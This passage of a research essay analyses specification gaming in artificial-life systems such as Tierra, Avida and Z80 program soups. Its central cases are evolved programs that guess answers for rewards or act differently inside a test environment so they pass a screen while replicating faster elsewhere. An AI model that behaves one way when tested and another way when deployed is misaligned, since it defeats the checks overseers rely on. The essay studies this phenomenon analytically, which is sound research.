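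Hickinbotham and colleagues based their account of how these defences worked on one run, but they found slower copying and similar checks in all the survivors. They had no comparison population that evolved without parasites, which would be hard to arrange because replicators keep mutating into parasites. The strongest evidence that parasites caused the slowdown is therefore the mechanism, since a self-scan wastes time in a world without parasites.

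Slower copying has also evolved for a reason unrelated to parasites. *Computational Life* describes a world in which all code lies on one long tape and the computer repeatedly starts executing it from a random position. The replicators that evolved there typically had a long stretch of useless code followed by a short working part. The paper suggests, but did not test, that this padding makes execution less likely to start partway through the working part, which usually causes an error. The padding also reduces how many copies a replicator can make, so selection appears to have favoured reliable copying over fast copying.

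### Soups that start without a replicator

Unlike Tierra, Avida and Stringmol, the main experiments of *Computational Life* began without a hand-written replicator. The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes in BFF, an extension of a very small programming language. The computer picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran them as one and separated them again. Some instructions copied bytes, so either program could alter itself or its partner. The number of programs never changed, so a program could replicate only by overwriting a partner.

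Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. To check whether replicators had been present from the beginning, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only three. A single replicator planted in the soup took over within that time in 22 per cent of runs, so if replicators had been common at the start, there would have been many more early takeovers. Switching off random mutation did not prevent takeovers, and in one version it made them slightly more frequent. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

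The researchers detected replicators by how well the soup compressed, because thousands of copies of one program take up little space when compressed. This method shows when a replicator has taken over, but it misses any that appeared and died out earlier. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, introduced a direct test. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the result next to new random bytes, and repeats this for five rounds in several parallel trials. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes reappear reliably.

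This test let them compare the soup with processes in which programs never interact. One process generated entirely new random programs. Another changed about one byte in 100 at each step, close to the rate at which programs in the soup changed. The researchers also varied how often each byte value occurred. The table gives the average number of programs they tested before finding the first replicator.

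| How new bytes were chosen | Entirely new programs | One byte in 100 changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| All byte values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies measured in the soup shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half of all bytes are instructions | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| As above, with the byte value 64 also made more common | 94,000 | 990,000 |
| The interacting soup, for comparison | 5 million | 5 million |

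To find a replicator, the soup needed about a sixth as many programs as uniform random sampling, but the best random method needed about a fiftieth as many as the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of bytes. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions in the original version of BFF, so making half of all bytes instructions helps a great deal. The value 64 was also chosen deliberately, because it helps a program line up the places it reads from and writes to, which are 64 bytes apart in this world. Both choices drew on knowledge of what a replicator needs. Changing one random byte in 100, which used no such knowledge, took almost 90 times as many programs as the soup. So interaction helps more than blind mutation, but less than well-chosen random bytes.

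A second experiment separated the appearance of replicators from their spread. In the soup, programs can copy pieces of code into each other, and these pieces can combine into longer ones. Knierim and colleagues blocked combinations above a certain size or number of generations. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator appeared within 50 million rounds in 40 per cent of runs.

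Selection for replication needs something that replicates, so replication can't have been the objective that guided the search for the first replicator. In the random-sampling experiments, replicators turned up even though no program left copies. The soup is a slightly less clear case, because fragments of code can spread before any whole program replicates. In one language that *Computational Life* tested, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators that copied whole programs built on it. But the blocking experiment suggests that this build-up is not necessary in BFF.

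In other languages, replicators are too rare to turn up this way. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion, and found 914 that could copy themselves, or one in 228 million. The shortest replicator written for *Computational Life* in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, was 60 bytes long. None arose in a SUBLEQ soup in billions of executions, although a planted replicator often took over quickly. Selection favoured replication there as soon as a replicator existed, but until then nothing moved the soup towards one. The designers of the block-stacking robot arm had dealt with a similar difficulty by rewarding intermediate steps, but a soup without a score has no such rewards.

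### Is there one quantity that selection increases?

A strain's growth rate, σQ, is a better candidate than copying speed for what selection favours, because it accounts for the Avida results. Researchers measured how each strain's average fitness fell as mutations increased, and could then predict when the slower strain would begin to win. Wilke and Adami also report a theoretical result that a single slow mutant in a population of faster programs has a chance of taking over if, and only if, the strain it would found has the advantage, whatever the mutant's own copying speed.

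But growth rate is a property of a family of related programs, and it changes with the mutation rate. It also predicts which strain will win only if each strain's growth rate doesn't depend on its rivals, which was not true in Stringmol. Researchers calculated how quickly the common replicators of each period in Stringmol would multiply by themselves, without mutation or parasites. When the check against parasites first spread, some replicators without it multiplied faster than the hand-written original, while the check slowed those that had it. The slower, protected type later became dominant. It would have had the higher growth rate if the calculation had included parasites, but that rate changes with the number of parasites, as is usual under frequency-dependent selection.

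Population size did not consistently rise either. It generally rose in the eight surviving Stringmol runs, but 12 other runs ended with no strings, and in the run that the researchers analysed in detail, the population shrank near the end when parasites returned.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues write that the program which repeatedly wins such competitions "is, in effect, the fitter one", even if the loser replicates faster. This makes "fitter" circular again, because it no longer refers to anything measurable before the competition. No single measurable quantity matches what selection favours in all these experiments, though copying speed is a good approximation in some of them and strain growth is a good approximation in more.

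If someone had chosen copying speed as the objective, the robust programs in Avida and the self-scanning strings in Stringmol would have done the opposite of gaming it, because they copied slowly and still displaced faster rivals. Stringmol's parasites look more like an example of gaming, because short strings that were quick to copy helped to wipe out whole populations. But Stringmol's designers had not adopted speed as a proxy for survival.

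Researchers have sometimes rejected a replicator for succeeding too easily. *Computational Life* describes an earlier world by Walter Fontana in which mathematical functions act on one another and produce new functions. The identity function returns whatever it receives, so when it acts on itself it produces a copy of itself, and it often filled the entire world. Some experiments added a rule to forbid it, which makes sense only if the experimenters wanted something besides copying.

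## Experiments in which the designers added a test

Forbidding the identity function ruled out one unwanted replicator. Designers can also let organisms copy themselves in any way that works, and add a test whose result affects how fast the organisms run or whether they survive. The designers write the test for a purpose, but an organism may pass it without serving that purpose.

### How Avida rewards tasks

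Avida's merit system is one such test. An organism reads numbers from an input buffer, works on them in its registers and writes results to an output buffer, where the software checks them. A correct answer to a rewarded task raises the organism's merit, and so its processor time. Ofria and Wilke explain that the extra time helps only if it exceeds the time the calculation takes, because only the leftover cycles can go towards replication.

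Suppose that an organism executes 200 instructions to copy itself, and that performing a task takes another 30 but doubles its merit. It now executes 230 instructions per copy but runs twice as fast, so it copies itself in the time an ordinary organism needs for 115 instructions. If the task took more than 200 instructions, the organism would copy itself more slowly than an ordinary one, even with the bonus.

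Rewards like this can produce what the designers want. In one experiment that Ofria and Wilke summarise, the target was "equals", an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and records where they match. It takes at least 19 coordinated instructions. The researchers evolved 50 populations in which only equals earned a reward, and 50 in which eight simpler operations earned rewards too. After about 17,000 generations, equals had evolved in 23 populations of the second group and in none of the first. All 23 solutions were different. In 20 of them, the mutation that completed the operation would have harmed the organism if equals had earned nothing. An article in Discover (2005) reports that when Ofria limited the supply of numbers for each operation, equals evolved in every trial and took a fifth as long.

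The researchers wanted to know whether a complex function could evolve by way of simpler ones, and the successful organisms did compute it. An explicit reward in a world of self-replicators therefore doesn't lead to gaming by itself. The 50 populations without intermediate rewards failed without gaming the reward, since their organisms neither performed equals nor collected the reward for it.

### Guesses that earned the bonus

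Avida's organisms gamed the reward when they could get it without calculating the answers. The input numbers were originally 16 binary digits long, and Ofria and Wilke report that organisms soon evolved to guess at answers, because guessing often took less time than calculating. They don't describe the guesses, but an organism that always answered zero, for example, would sometimes be right without reading its inputs. The logic operation AND gives a 1 only where both inputs have a 1. With two random inputs, each digit of the answer is 0 three times out of four, so a 16-digit answer is all zeros with probability (3/4)¹⁶, or about one in 100. With 32 digits, the length the developers then adopted, the probability falls to about one in 10,000.

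Guessing is specification gaming even in the narrow sense. The designers rewarded correct outputs because they wanted organisms to calculate, and guessing earned the reward without the calculation. Ofria and Wilke wrote that the organisms had found the most efficient solution to the problem, but that "it wasn't the problem we had thought we were giving". Guessing defeated only the purpose of the reward. The guessers worked well as replicators, running faster and leaving more copies.

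### Ofria's screen against faster mutants

Lehman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Ofria studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well at such rates by earning task bonuses or by becoming robust to mutation. To separate the two effects, he tried to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate.

After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment to measure how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it; otherwise it stayed in the population.

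Replication rates held steady at first, then began to climb. Ofria eventually found that he had been giving organisms the same input numbers in every test, whereas the inputs in the population were random. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read the test's numbers. The system let them stay because they appeared not to replicate in the test, but in the population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

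The trait could evolve without any organism understanding that it was in a test. A mutation that made a program halt on particular inputs would have done it little harm in the population, where those inputs rarely came up, and it protected the program from deletion. The screen may also have helped to preserve the trait. If the system measured parents in the same test environment, a parent that halted there had a replication rate of zero. A mutant that lost the trait would then replicate in the test and count as faster than its parent, so the system would delete it.

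Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs organisms received in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms evolved to perform speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. For instance, a program could perform a task only when the first random input was odd. Such a mutant had a 50 per cent chance of skipping the task during the test, in which case it passed and replicated faster afterwards.

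A calculation with invented numbers shows why an organism can do better by performing a task some of the time than by always or never performing it. Suppose that the task doubles an organism's speed and that half of all offspring carry a new, otherwise harmless mutation. The system tests only these mutated offspring, once each, and deletes any that perform the task during the test.

| Share of the time an organism performs the task | Average speed | Share of offspring that survive the screen | Surviving offspring, relative to never performing it |
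|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 0.875 | 1.09 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Three quarters | 1.75 | 0.625 | 1.09 |
| Always | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An organism that always performs the task is twice as fast but loses half its offspring, so it gains nothing. One that performs it half the time gains 12.5 per cent. The best share depends on the numbers chosen, but the loophole exists regardless of them because the system sampled a mutant's behaviour once, while the mutant kept the benefit of speed for the rest of its life and passed it to its unmutated offspring.

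Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring replication rates in the population itself. He tracked these rates along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by replicating slowly where it was measured and quickly elsewhere, because the system now measured the rate that Ofria wanted to hold constant.

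Lehman and colleagues cite the 2001 study of survival of the flattest as the research that used the screen. The study's abstract doesn't mention a screen, and neither does a later summary by Ofria and Wilke, who co-wrote the study. Discover printed Ofria's version of the story in 2005, well before the 2018 collection. The magazine dates the experiment to "not long ago", which would fit follow-up work better than a study published four years earlier.

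The two accounts also differ about what the organisms did. Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms halted their replication in the test. According to Discover, they stopped processing the numbers. They would then have lost their task bonuses and looked slow, but they might still have copied themselves. Either behaviour would get a mutant past the screen. Neither account includes any of the organisms' code, which would show which behaviour occurred.

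### A penalty for running time

Cicala and colleagues built a test into their soup of random programs and studied its effects in many runs. They divided the soup's 2¹⁹ programs among 32 grids, which they called niches. Each niche had its own polynomial for its programs to evaluate. Eighteen were linear (such as 2n), ten were quadratic and four were cubic. The programs were machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor with no multiply instruction, so the harder polynomials required loops of repeated addition.

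In each round, every program has a one in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced at random. The system then pairs programs with neighbours or, one time in 20, with partners from anywhere in the soup. Before a pair can interact, the system tests the first program by running it next to 32 bytes of zeros instead of a partner, for at most 512 instructions, with an input between 0 and 15 in register D. The program passes if it leaves the right answer in another register for three different inputs.

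A program that fails has a 0.3 chance of going on to interact. For a program that passes, the chance is

1 − C·k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it executed in the test and C is the strength of a penalty for running time. At the usual strength of 0.3, a correct program that halts after 15 instructions has a 0.99 chance of interacting, while one that never halts has a chance of 0.7. At 0.7, the strongest penalty the researchers tried, a correct program that never halts does no better than one that fails.

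A program that is right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs passes the three-question test 81 per cent of the time. To allow for this, the researchers counted a task as solved in their results only when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche were right for all 16 inputs. A nearly correct program could therefore gain interactions without adding to the paper's count of solved tasks.

Cicala and colleagues ran the system 100 times at each of eight penalty strengths from 0 to 0.7. Programs evolved to halt once they had computed their answer, and the average number of instructions executed in the test fell as the penalty rose. The rank correlation between the two was −0.61 across the 800 runs, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises.

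In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and in the interaction. Register D holds the input during the test, so it is non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, but it always starts at zero in an interaction. Some programs halted early only if the register was not zero, so they could keep running when they had a partner. The rank correlation between the strength of the penalty and the frequency of this conditional halting was 0.21.

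To measure conditional halting, the researchers took the programs that gave the right output for one randomly chosen input. They ran each program once with that input in register D and once with zero there, and recorded whether it halted each time. The method slightly undercounts conditional halting because the two runs are identical when the chosen input is zero.

Other programs used the same cue to skip copying in the test. During the test, the system discards whatever a program writes into the empty half of memory, so copying only adds to the penalty. One program that evolved to compute 2n copied itself anyway, using 46 of its 55 instructions. A program for n² avoided this by using two of its bytes in two ways. When register D isn't zero, the processor reads the two bytes as part of a memory address and goes on to the arithmetic. When D is zero, a jump makes the processor start reading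 at a different byte, so it reads the same two bytes as the instruction that copies the program into its partner. Avoiding 46 wasted instructions raises the chance of interacting by only 2.7 percentage points at the usual penalty and 6.3 points at the strongest.

### The controls and the harder tasks

The best comparison for the halting results is between the runs with a penalty and those without, all from the set of 800. Two other controls in the paper are about replication. In the first, Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, so that every program went straight to the interaction. Compact replicators, which use a single instruction to copy the whole program, still displaced the earlier ones that needed all 32 bytes, but they took longer. They had an advantage even without tasks because they were more likely to survive mutation. Removing the tasks also raised every program's chance of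 interacting to 1.

When the researchers disabled that copying instruction and most of the similar ones, programs evolved a loop that repeated the one remaining, which copies a single byte at a time. These programs consistently took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks they still hadn't fully done so after ten million rounds. The reward for arithmetic therefore affected how programs copied themselves, although the designers had attached it only to the answers.

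The second control replaced self-copying with a built-in rule that wrote an exact copy of the first program over the second. Programs could then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and they solved more of the hard tasks. They solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60 per cent when they had to copy themselves. They solved the cubic tasks in 21 to 31 per cent of runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent. Programs in this version run only during the test, not during interactions, so they cannot behave one way in the test and another way in interactions.

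With self-copying, solutions to a given task also descended from a wider range of other niches, even when the researchers varied the mutation rate. But this wider range did not make the soup better at solving tasks.

Rewarding a hard task directly often achieved little. When each niche was cut off from the others, no population solved anything beyond the linear polynomials. Giving the whole soup a single task made the population working on it 32 times larger but didn't help much, and neither did partial credit for close answers. Harder solutions evolved when programs occasionally crossed between niches, bringing working code for easier tasks. The researchers also gave the whole soup a sequence of tasks based on the routes that successful lineages had taken. The soup did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks with this sequence than with one that went from easier to harder. The isolated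 populations didn't produce what the designers wanted, but this wasn't gaming, because they also failed the test.

### When telling a test apart is gaming

Programs in both experiments evolved to behave differently inside and outside a test, but only Ofria's organisms defeated the test's purpose. Ofria used an organism's speed in the test environment as a stand-in for its speed in the population, and the organisms became slow in the test while getting faster in the population. Cicala and colleagues penalized programs for the steps they took to solve a task. Programs that halted early took fewer steps but still had to give the right answers, and the copying that some of them skipped would have achieved nothing in the test.

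Lehman and colleagues describe a limit on processor use that did lead to gaming. The limit was meant to prevent runaway computation in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using no processor time and repairing nothing. Programs in the soup could not benefit from stopping in this way, because the penalty made a difference only to programs that had passed the test.

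The verdict on conditional halting would change if the researchers had wanted programs to save steps everywhere and had used the test to estimate how many steps each program took in general. A program that saved steps only in the test would then have been gaming it, even with exactly the same code. The two experiments differ in what the designers were using the test to find out or control, which nobody could discover by reading the programs alone.

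Ofria's case also meets Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of hackability. Let the proxy reward be 1 for a mutant that passes the screen and 0 for one that fails, and let the true reward be higher the more slowly a mutant replicates in the population. A mutant that replicates 10 per cent faster than its parent, both in the test and in the population, fails the screen, while one that is 50 per cent faster in the population but halts in the test passes. Replacing the first with the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. This true reward is based on something the designer wanted, unlike the number of do-nothing instructions in a Tierran program.

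Even so, Ofria's organisms did not game self-replication, because they left more copies than their ancestors did, and the copies were real. Natural selection worked as it had before he added the screen. The screen was a new danger in the environment, and Lehman and colleagues compare it to a predator. But prey that play dead defeat only a predator's own interest in eating them, whereas Ofria had a purpose for the screen, which was to keep replication rates constant.

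In these cases, gaming begins when a designer relies on a test to produce or prevent something that the test doesn't measure directly. The guessers passed their test without calculating, and Ofria's organisms passed theirs without staying slow. The successful organisms in the equals experiment also passed a test, but they did it by doing what the designers wanted. Tierra's 72etq is similar to the gaming cases, but the size-neutral setting it exploited didn't check for any particular behavior.

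### One story and 800 runs

Ofria's case rests on his own account. Neither published version gives the number of populations that evolved the behaviour, how long it took or how much faster the organisms became. Lehman and colleagues chose it from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so its inclusion doesn't show how often such things happen. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are, though a survey would also depend on researchers' own accounts.

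If the account is accurate, this one case is enough to show that self-replicators can evolve to defeat a test. The order of events also supports part of Ofria's explanation. When he changed the inputs, the organisms' behaviour changed, which would be hard to explain if the fixed inputs had not been the cue. He then measured replication in the population itself, and the improvements stopped. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison, because he may have changed other things along the way, and evolving under one version of the test could have affected how the population responded to the next.

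Cicala and colleagues set the penalty themselves and repeated each setting 100 times, so they can attribute the difference in running time to the penalty with much more confidence. However, the strength of the penalty explains only part of the variation between runs. Squaring its rank correlation with the number of instructions executed gives the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with the other, which is about 37 per cent. For conditional halting, the share is about 4 per cent, so the strength of the penalty explains very little about which runs evolved it. Chance probably mattered more, since a program needs the right mutations before selection can favour them.

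The replicated experiment makes one part of Ofria's story easier to believe by showing that very short programs can evolve to respond to a value that differs between a test and ordinary running. But programs in the soup had a simpler cue, since they only had to tell zero from other numbers, while Ofria's organisms responded to particular inputs. A direct check would be to run the screen in 50 new Avida populations with fixed test inputs and in 50 with random ones, then count how many in each group became faster. The software is free, and 50 populations per group were enough for a clear result in the equals experiment.

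## The designers' hope for growing complexity

Ray wanted Tierra to produce growing diversity and complexity as well as replication. Tierra had no test like Ofria's screen for its organisms to defeat, so if the parasites and other exploits gamed anything he cared about, it was most likely this hope.

### What Ray wanted from Tierra

Ray planned to skip the origin of life by writing an organism that could already copy itself. He would then improve the system until it was on the threshold of something like the Cambrian explosion, and "allow the complexity and diversity of the digital system to explode spontaneously". He also wanted synthetic life to evolve structures and processes that its creator had neither designed nor imagined. This hope is very hard to specify, because Ray would already have imagined any structure he could list in advance.

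Parasites were part of Ray's plan for increasing complexity, because each new exploit gives other organisms something to adapt to, and their adaptations do the same in turn. Ray called this process "auto-catalytic", meaning that it feeds itself.

His first counts looked promising, but they were running totals, which can only go up, and they don't show whether the later organisms did anything new. A run of 526 million instructions produced organisms of 366 different lengths, 93 of which reached a population of at least five. A run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 lengths, 367 of which reached that level. Standish's *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that most of Tierra's diversity appears in the earliest stage of a run. Taylor (2020) writes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that the lack of continuing innovation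 in Tierra and similar worlds started research on open-ended evolution as a field.

### Complexity in a run of Tierra

Program length is a poor measure of complexity, because a program can carry instructions that make no difference to what it does. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, used a measure that ignores such padding. It depends on how many different programs behave in the same way. Tierra has 32 instructions, so if ω is the number of programs of length ℓ that behave like organism x, the complexity of x, in instructions, is

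C(x) = ℓ − log₃₂ ω,

with ℓ taken large enough for the result to settle. Suppose that an organism has 80 instructions, of which 60 must be exactly as they are and 20 could be anything. Then 32²⁰ programs of that length behave alike, the logarithm is 20, and the complexity is 60. If four of the 32 possible instructions would work at some position, that position counts as 0.6 of an instruction.

Standish tested whether two programs behaved alike by pairing each with other organisms from the run, one at a time, and comparing the results. He estimated ω by sampling mutants, which took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

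The run lasted six billion instructions at the size-neutral setting, and Standish reduced its organisms to 26 types with distinct behaviour. Organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526, but he found no sign of rising complexity. Grouping his 26 estimates by when each type first appeared suggests a decline:

| First appearance, in instructions executed | Types | Lengths | Complexity, range | Complexity, median |
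|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 million | 8 | 45–157 | 5–70 | 63 |
| 100 to 500 million | 9 | 128–236 | 26–64 | 50 |
| After 2 billion | 9 | 38–397 | 26–44 | 36 |

The ancestor that Ray wrote by hand scored highest, at 70. The 45-instruction parasite scored 37, and a 397-instruction organism that appeared much later scored only 34. These figures come from one run and weight every type equally, whether it was common or rare.

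They also conflict with Ray's judgement. An organism's score on this measure can't exceed its length, so 72etq, which Ray considered a gain in complexity, would get at most 36. Ray was judging how intricate the code was, while Standish was estimating how much of it had to be exactly right.

Standish himself later suggested that researchers should judge Tierra by the complexity of its whole community rather than by that of its individual organisms. He argued that the fossil record since the Cambrian contains little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex, whereas ecosystems plainly have. But he knew of no good way to measure the complexity of Tierra's community.

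### How long new forms last

Other statistics measure whether evolution keeps producing new forms that persist, regardless of their complexity. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) gave each type of organism a counter and added one for every time step that the type existed. If ten types have each lasted 200 steps, the diversity is 10, the total activity is 2,000 and the mean activity is 200. Another statistic, new activity, covers types that have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are well adapted.

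A type can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues paired each run with a "neutral shadow". Whenever an organism was born or died in the real run, a randomly chosen one reproduced or died in the shadow. They counted only activity above the shadow's level as evidence of adaptation.

They then sorted evolving systems into three classes. In the first, no adaptive activity occurs. In the second, well-adapted types keep arriving, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits. In the third, diversity grows without limit. The fossil record fell into the third class, both for 7,111 families of all kinds and for 3,358 families of marine animals. Recent rocks are easier to sample, however, which exaggerates the growth. John Holland's Echo, a world in which agents fight, trade and mate, never got beyond the second class at any setting they tried. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary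 Statistics* reports that Bedau applied the statistics to Tierra and did not find unbounded growth there either.

Bedau and colleagues offered their classes as an "objective, quantitative test of success" for artificial life, and Geb, Channon's world of organisms controlled by neural networks, soon passed it. Channon reports in *Passing the ALife test* that mean activity in typical runs kept rising for six million time steps. Diversity could not rise indefinitely because Geb holds at most 400 organisms, so Channon relied on a variant of the third class in which mean activity grows without limit instead. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this variant in a footnote but never observed it.

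He then looked for faults in the test and found a serious one. If a world always contains 50 components and one of them has existed since the beginning, the mean activity after t steps is at least t/50, which grows for ever even if nothing else lasts. Channon proposed using the median, which a single survivor can't raise much. Geb's median activity, compared with its shadow's, appeared to be bounded. But he distrusted that result too, because a shadow gradually becomes so unlike the real population that the comparison is no longer meaningful. He called his results encouraging but not conclusive.

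### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

The programs that shrank in Tierra have a laboratory counterpart. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to RNA molecules "if the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible. They put the RNA of a bacterial virus, Qβ, into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the time between them in stages to five minutes. Molecules that the enzyme finished copying early were more likely to be in the next sample.

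In a cell, the virus's RNA also has to encode its protein coat and part of the copying enzyme, but in the tube those stretches only slowed copying. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The enzyme was producing RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start, and since each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes a variant that shrank from 3,300 nucleotides, the units of RNA, to 470, a loss of 86 per cent. It may refer to another variant or a later measurement.

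After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce working virus. This wasn't gaming, because the experimenters wanted fast copying and shortened the intervals between transfers to get it. In a 1965 experiment, by contrast, Spiegelman wanted to show that RNA made in a test tube could still infect bacteria. If he had judged success only by copying speed, a fast-copying molecule that infected nothing would have gamed his measure. He tested infection directly, and after fifteen transfers the RNA could still infect bacteria.

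The parallel with Tierra is imperfect. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that these molecules rely on an enzyme to copy them and had to keep the parts it recognises. They resemble Tierra's parasite more than its 22-instruction replicator, because the parasite had also dropped its copying machinery and kept what it needed to use another program's.

Neither case shows that replication always favours simplicity. Spiegelman thought that before cells existed, selection could have made such molecules longer and more complex wherever that solved a problem for them. Neither his test tubes nor the equal slices of processor time in Tierra posed such a problem.

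### Genesis after the score was removed

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that complexity still levels off in most artificial evolutionary systems. Genesis, one of the newest such systems, is a world of 512 agents living among reacting chemicals on a grid. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, describes it as having no fitness function and no objectives specified by the designer. Its first version, however, scored agents on how fast they acquired energy. In the next version, Sharma reduced the weight of that score to zero over 2,000 generations and let evolution continue until generation 10,000.

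Seven of 12 runs stayed active, meaning that typically at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. Complexity was scored by how well a compression program could shorten a record of the agents' traits, and in all seven active runs the score levelled off between 140 and 155. In a later experiment, agents could alter their surroundings by releasing a chemical. Complexity did not grow at all across 20 runs of 50,000 generations, half of which were controls where the release had no effect.

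Whether Genesis lacks an objective is debatable. A genome's metabolic cost rises with its length to the power 1.5, so a genome four times as long has eight times the metabolic cost, and the system rejects offspring whose cost is too high. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, argues that this is a constraint and not a fitness signal, because nothing in the system selects for a lower cost once an agent is under the limit. The distinction is reasonable, and Tierra's limited memory also constrains organisms without scoring them.

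But the defence covers only the cost. Genesis also chooses survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions. One agent beats another if it does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. The designer picked these measures, even though they aren't combined into a single number, and resource acquisition looks very similar to the score that Sharma removed. The system also keeps an archive of novel genomes and puts some back when novelty runs low. Without the component that manages this archive, more than 90 per cent of runs failed. So the first result shows that evolution can continue without one overall score, but not that it can continue without the designer's preferences.

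In the newest version, the agents' neural networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 as their environments evolved with them. Sharma interprets this growth as useful complexity, partly because a run that capped networks at 52 nodes stagnated. But the evidence comes from a single random seed, and the large network's performance held steady until Sharma had removed 80 per cent of its connections. A measure like Standish's, which discounts parts that make no difference, might show much less growth.

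### Whether organisms can game a hope

By Standish's measure, Ray's hope for complex organisms was not fulfilled. But a hope can fail without anyone gaming it. Suppose a government abolishes a tariff in the hope that manufacturers will become more inventive, and they don't. They haven't gamed anything. If the government instead pays them for each patent, and they file worthless patents, they have gamed the payment, because they are producing the sign of inventiveness that it rewards without being inventive.

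Tierra's rules resemble the first policy. They allocate processor time by size and remove organisms by age and errors, and organisms gain nothing from being or appearing complex. Ray's hope was also too vague for an organism to satisfy literally. Nearly 30 years later, *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) still described formalising open-endedness as a grand challenge.

The best reply is that Ray expressed his hope through the rules, which arguably makes them a specification in the broad sense. Evolution complied fully with those rules but produced something other than what he hoped for. Designers can fail to get the result they want whether they rely on an environment or a score to produce it.

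Taylor gives a reason to doubt that the rules specified complexity in any useful sense. Ray built Tierra partly to study how single-celled life became many-celled, but Taylor objects that no theory of that transition guided the design, so Ray had no principled basis for choosing which features to include. The rules could still be a specification of complexity, though a bad one. In that case, any failure to produce complexity would be a flaw in the rules rather than gaming by the self-replicating programs.

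Showing that an exploit gamed Ray's hope would therefore require evidence that it hindered the growth of complexity. The sources mostly explain the limits on complexity in other ways. Standish reports the common view that organisms in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment, and Taylor blames the narrow range of interactions that Tierra allows. Parasites are not the cause in either explanation, and Ray thought they helped complexity grow.

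Padding is a better candidate for gaming than parasitism. Standish found that organisms at the size-neutral setting grew by filling up with junk, which makes them look more complex if judged by length. But that setting was meant only to remove a penalty on length. If an operator set the slicer to favour long programs because complex programs tend to be long, padding would gain processor time without adding complexity, much like the worthless patents. Ray did run Tierra with a slicer that favoured large organisms, but he doesn't say he did so to obtain complexity.

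Other designers have made selection favour what they hoped to see. Adami and Brown designed Avida "for evolution towards complexity", and its developers rewarded organisms for computing. Standish notes that complexity rose under such rewards. The same kind of reward also let organisms benefit from guessing, which no organism in Tierra could have done.

### Worlds chosen for their scores

Bedau and colleagues call their counters "purely observational devices". Switching them off would not change any birth or death in a run, so no organism can gain by raising its count. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) includes the same separation in its definition of open-endedness. An observer who may not intervene in the system judges whether it keeps producing things that the observer's model of its past output fails to predict.

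Researchers do change the settings between runs, though, based on what they measured. A measure that organisms can't affect to their advantage may therefore still determine which worlds researchers keep. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish tried 11 settings of the slicer's power, from 0.9 to 1, to find the one that produced the most complexity. He ran each for up to ten billion instructions with two sources of random numbers. At a power of 1, organisms grew until one filled more than half the memory and had no room to copy itself. Powers of 0.95 and 0.96 worked best, and one organism reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity.

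Standish scored each run by its single most complex organism. In the best run, that organism appeared within the first 50 million instructions, or 0.5 per cent of the run, and only simple types arose after 4.1 billion instructions. A setting can therefore score well without producing the continuing growth in complexity that the search was meant to find. Standish called the work a small pilot study and acknowledged that it gave no evidence of open-ended growth.

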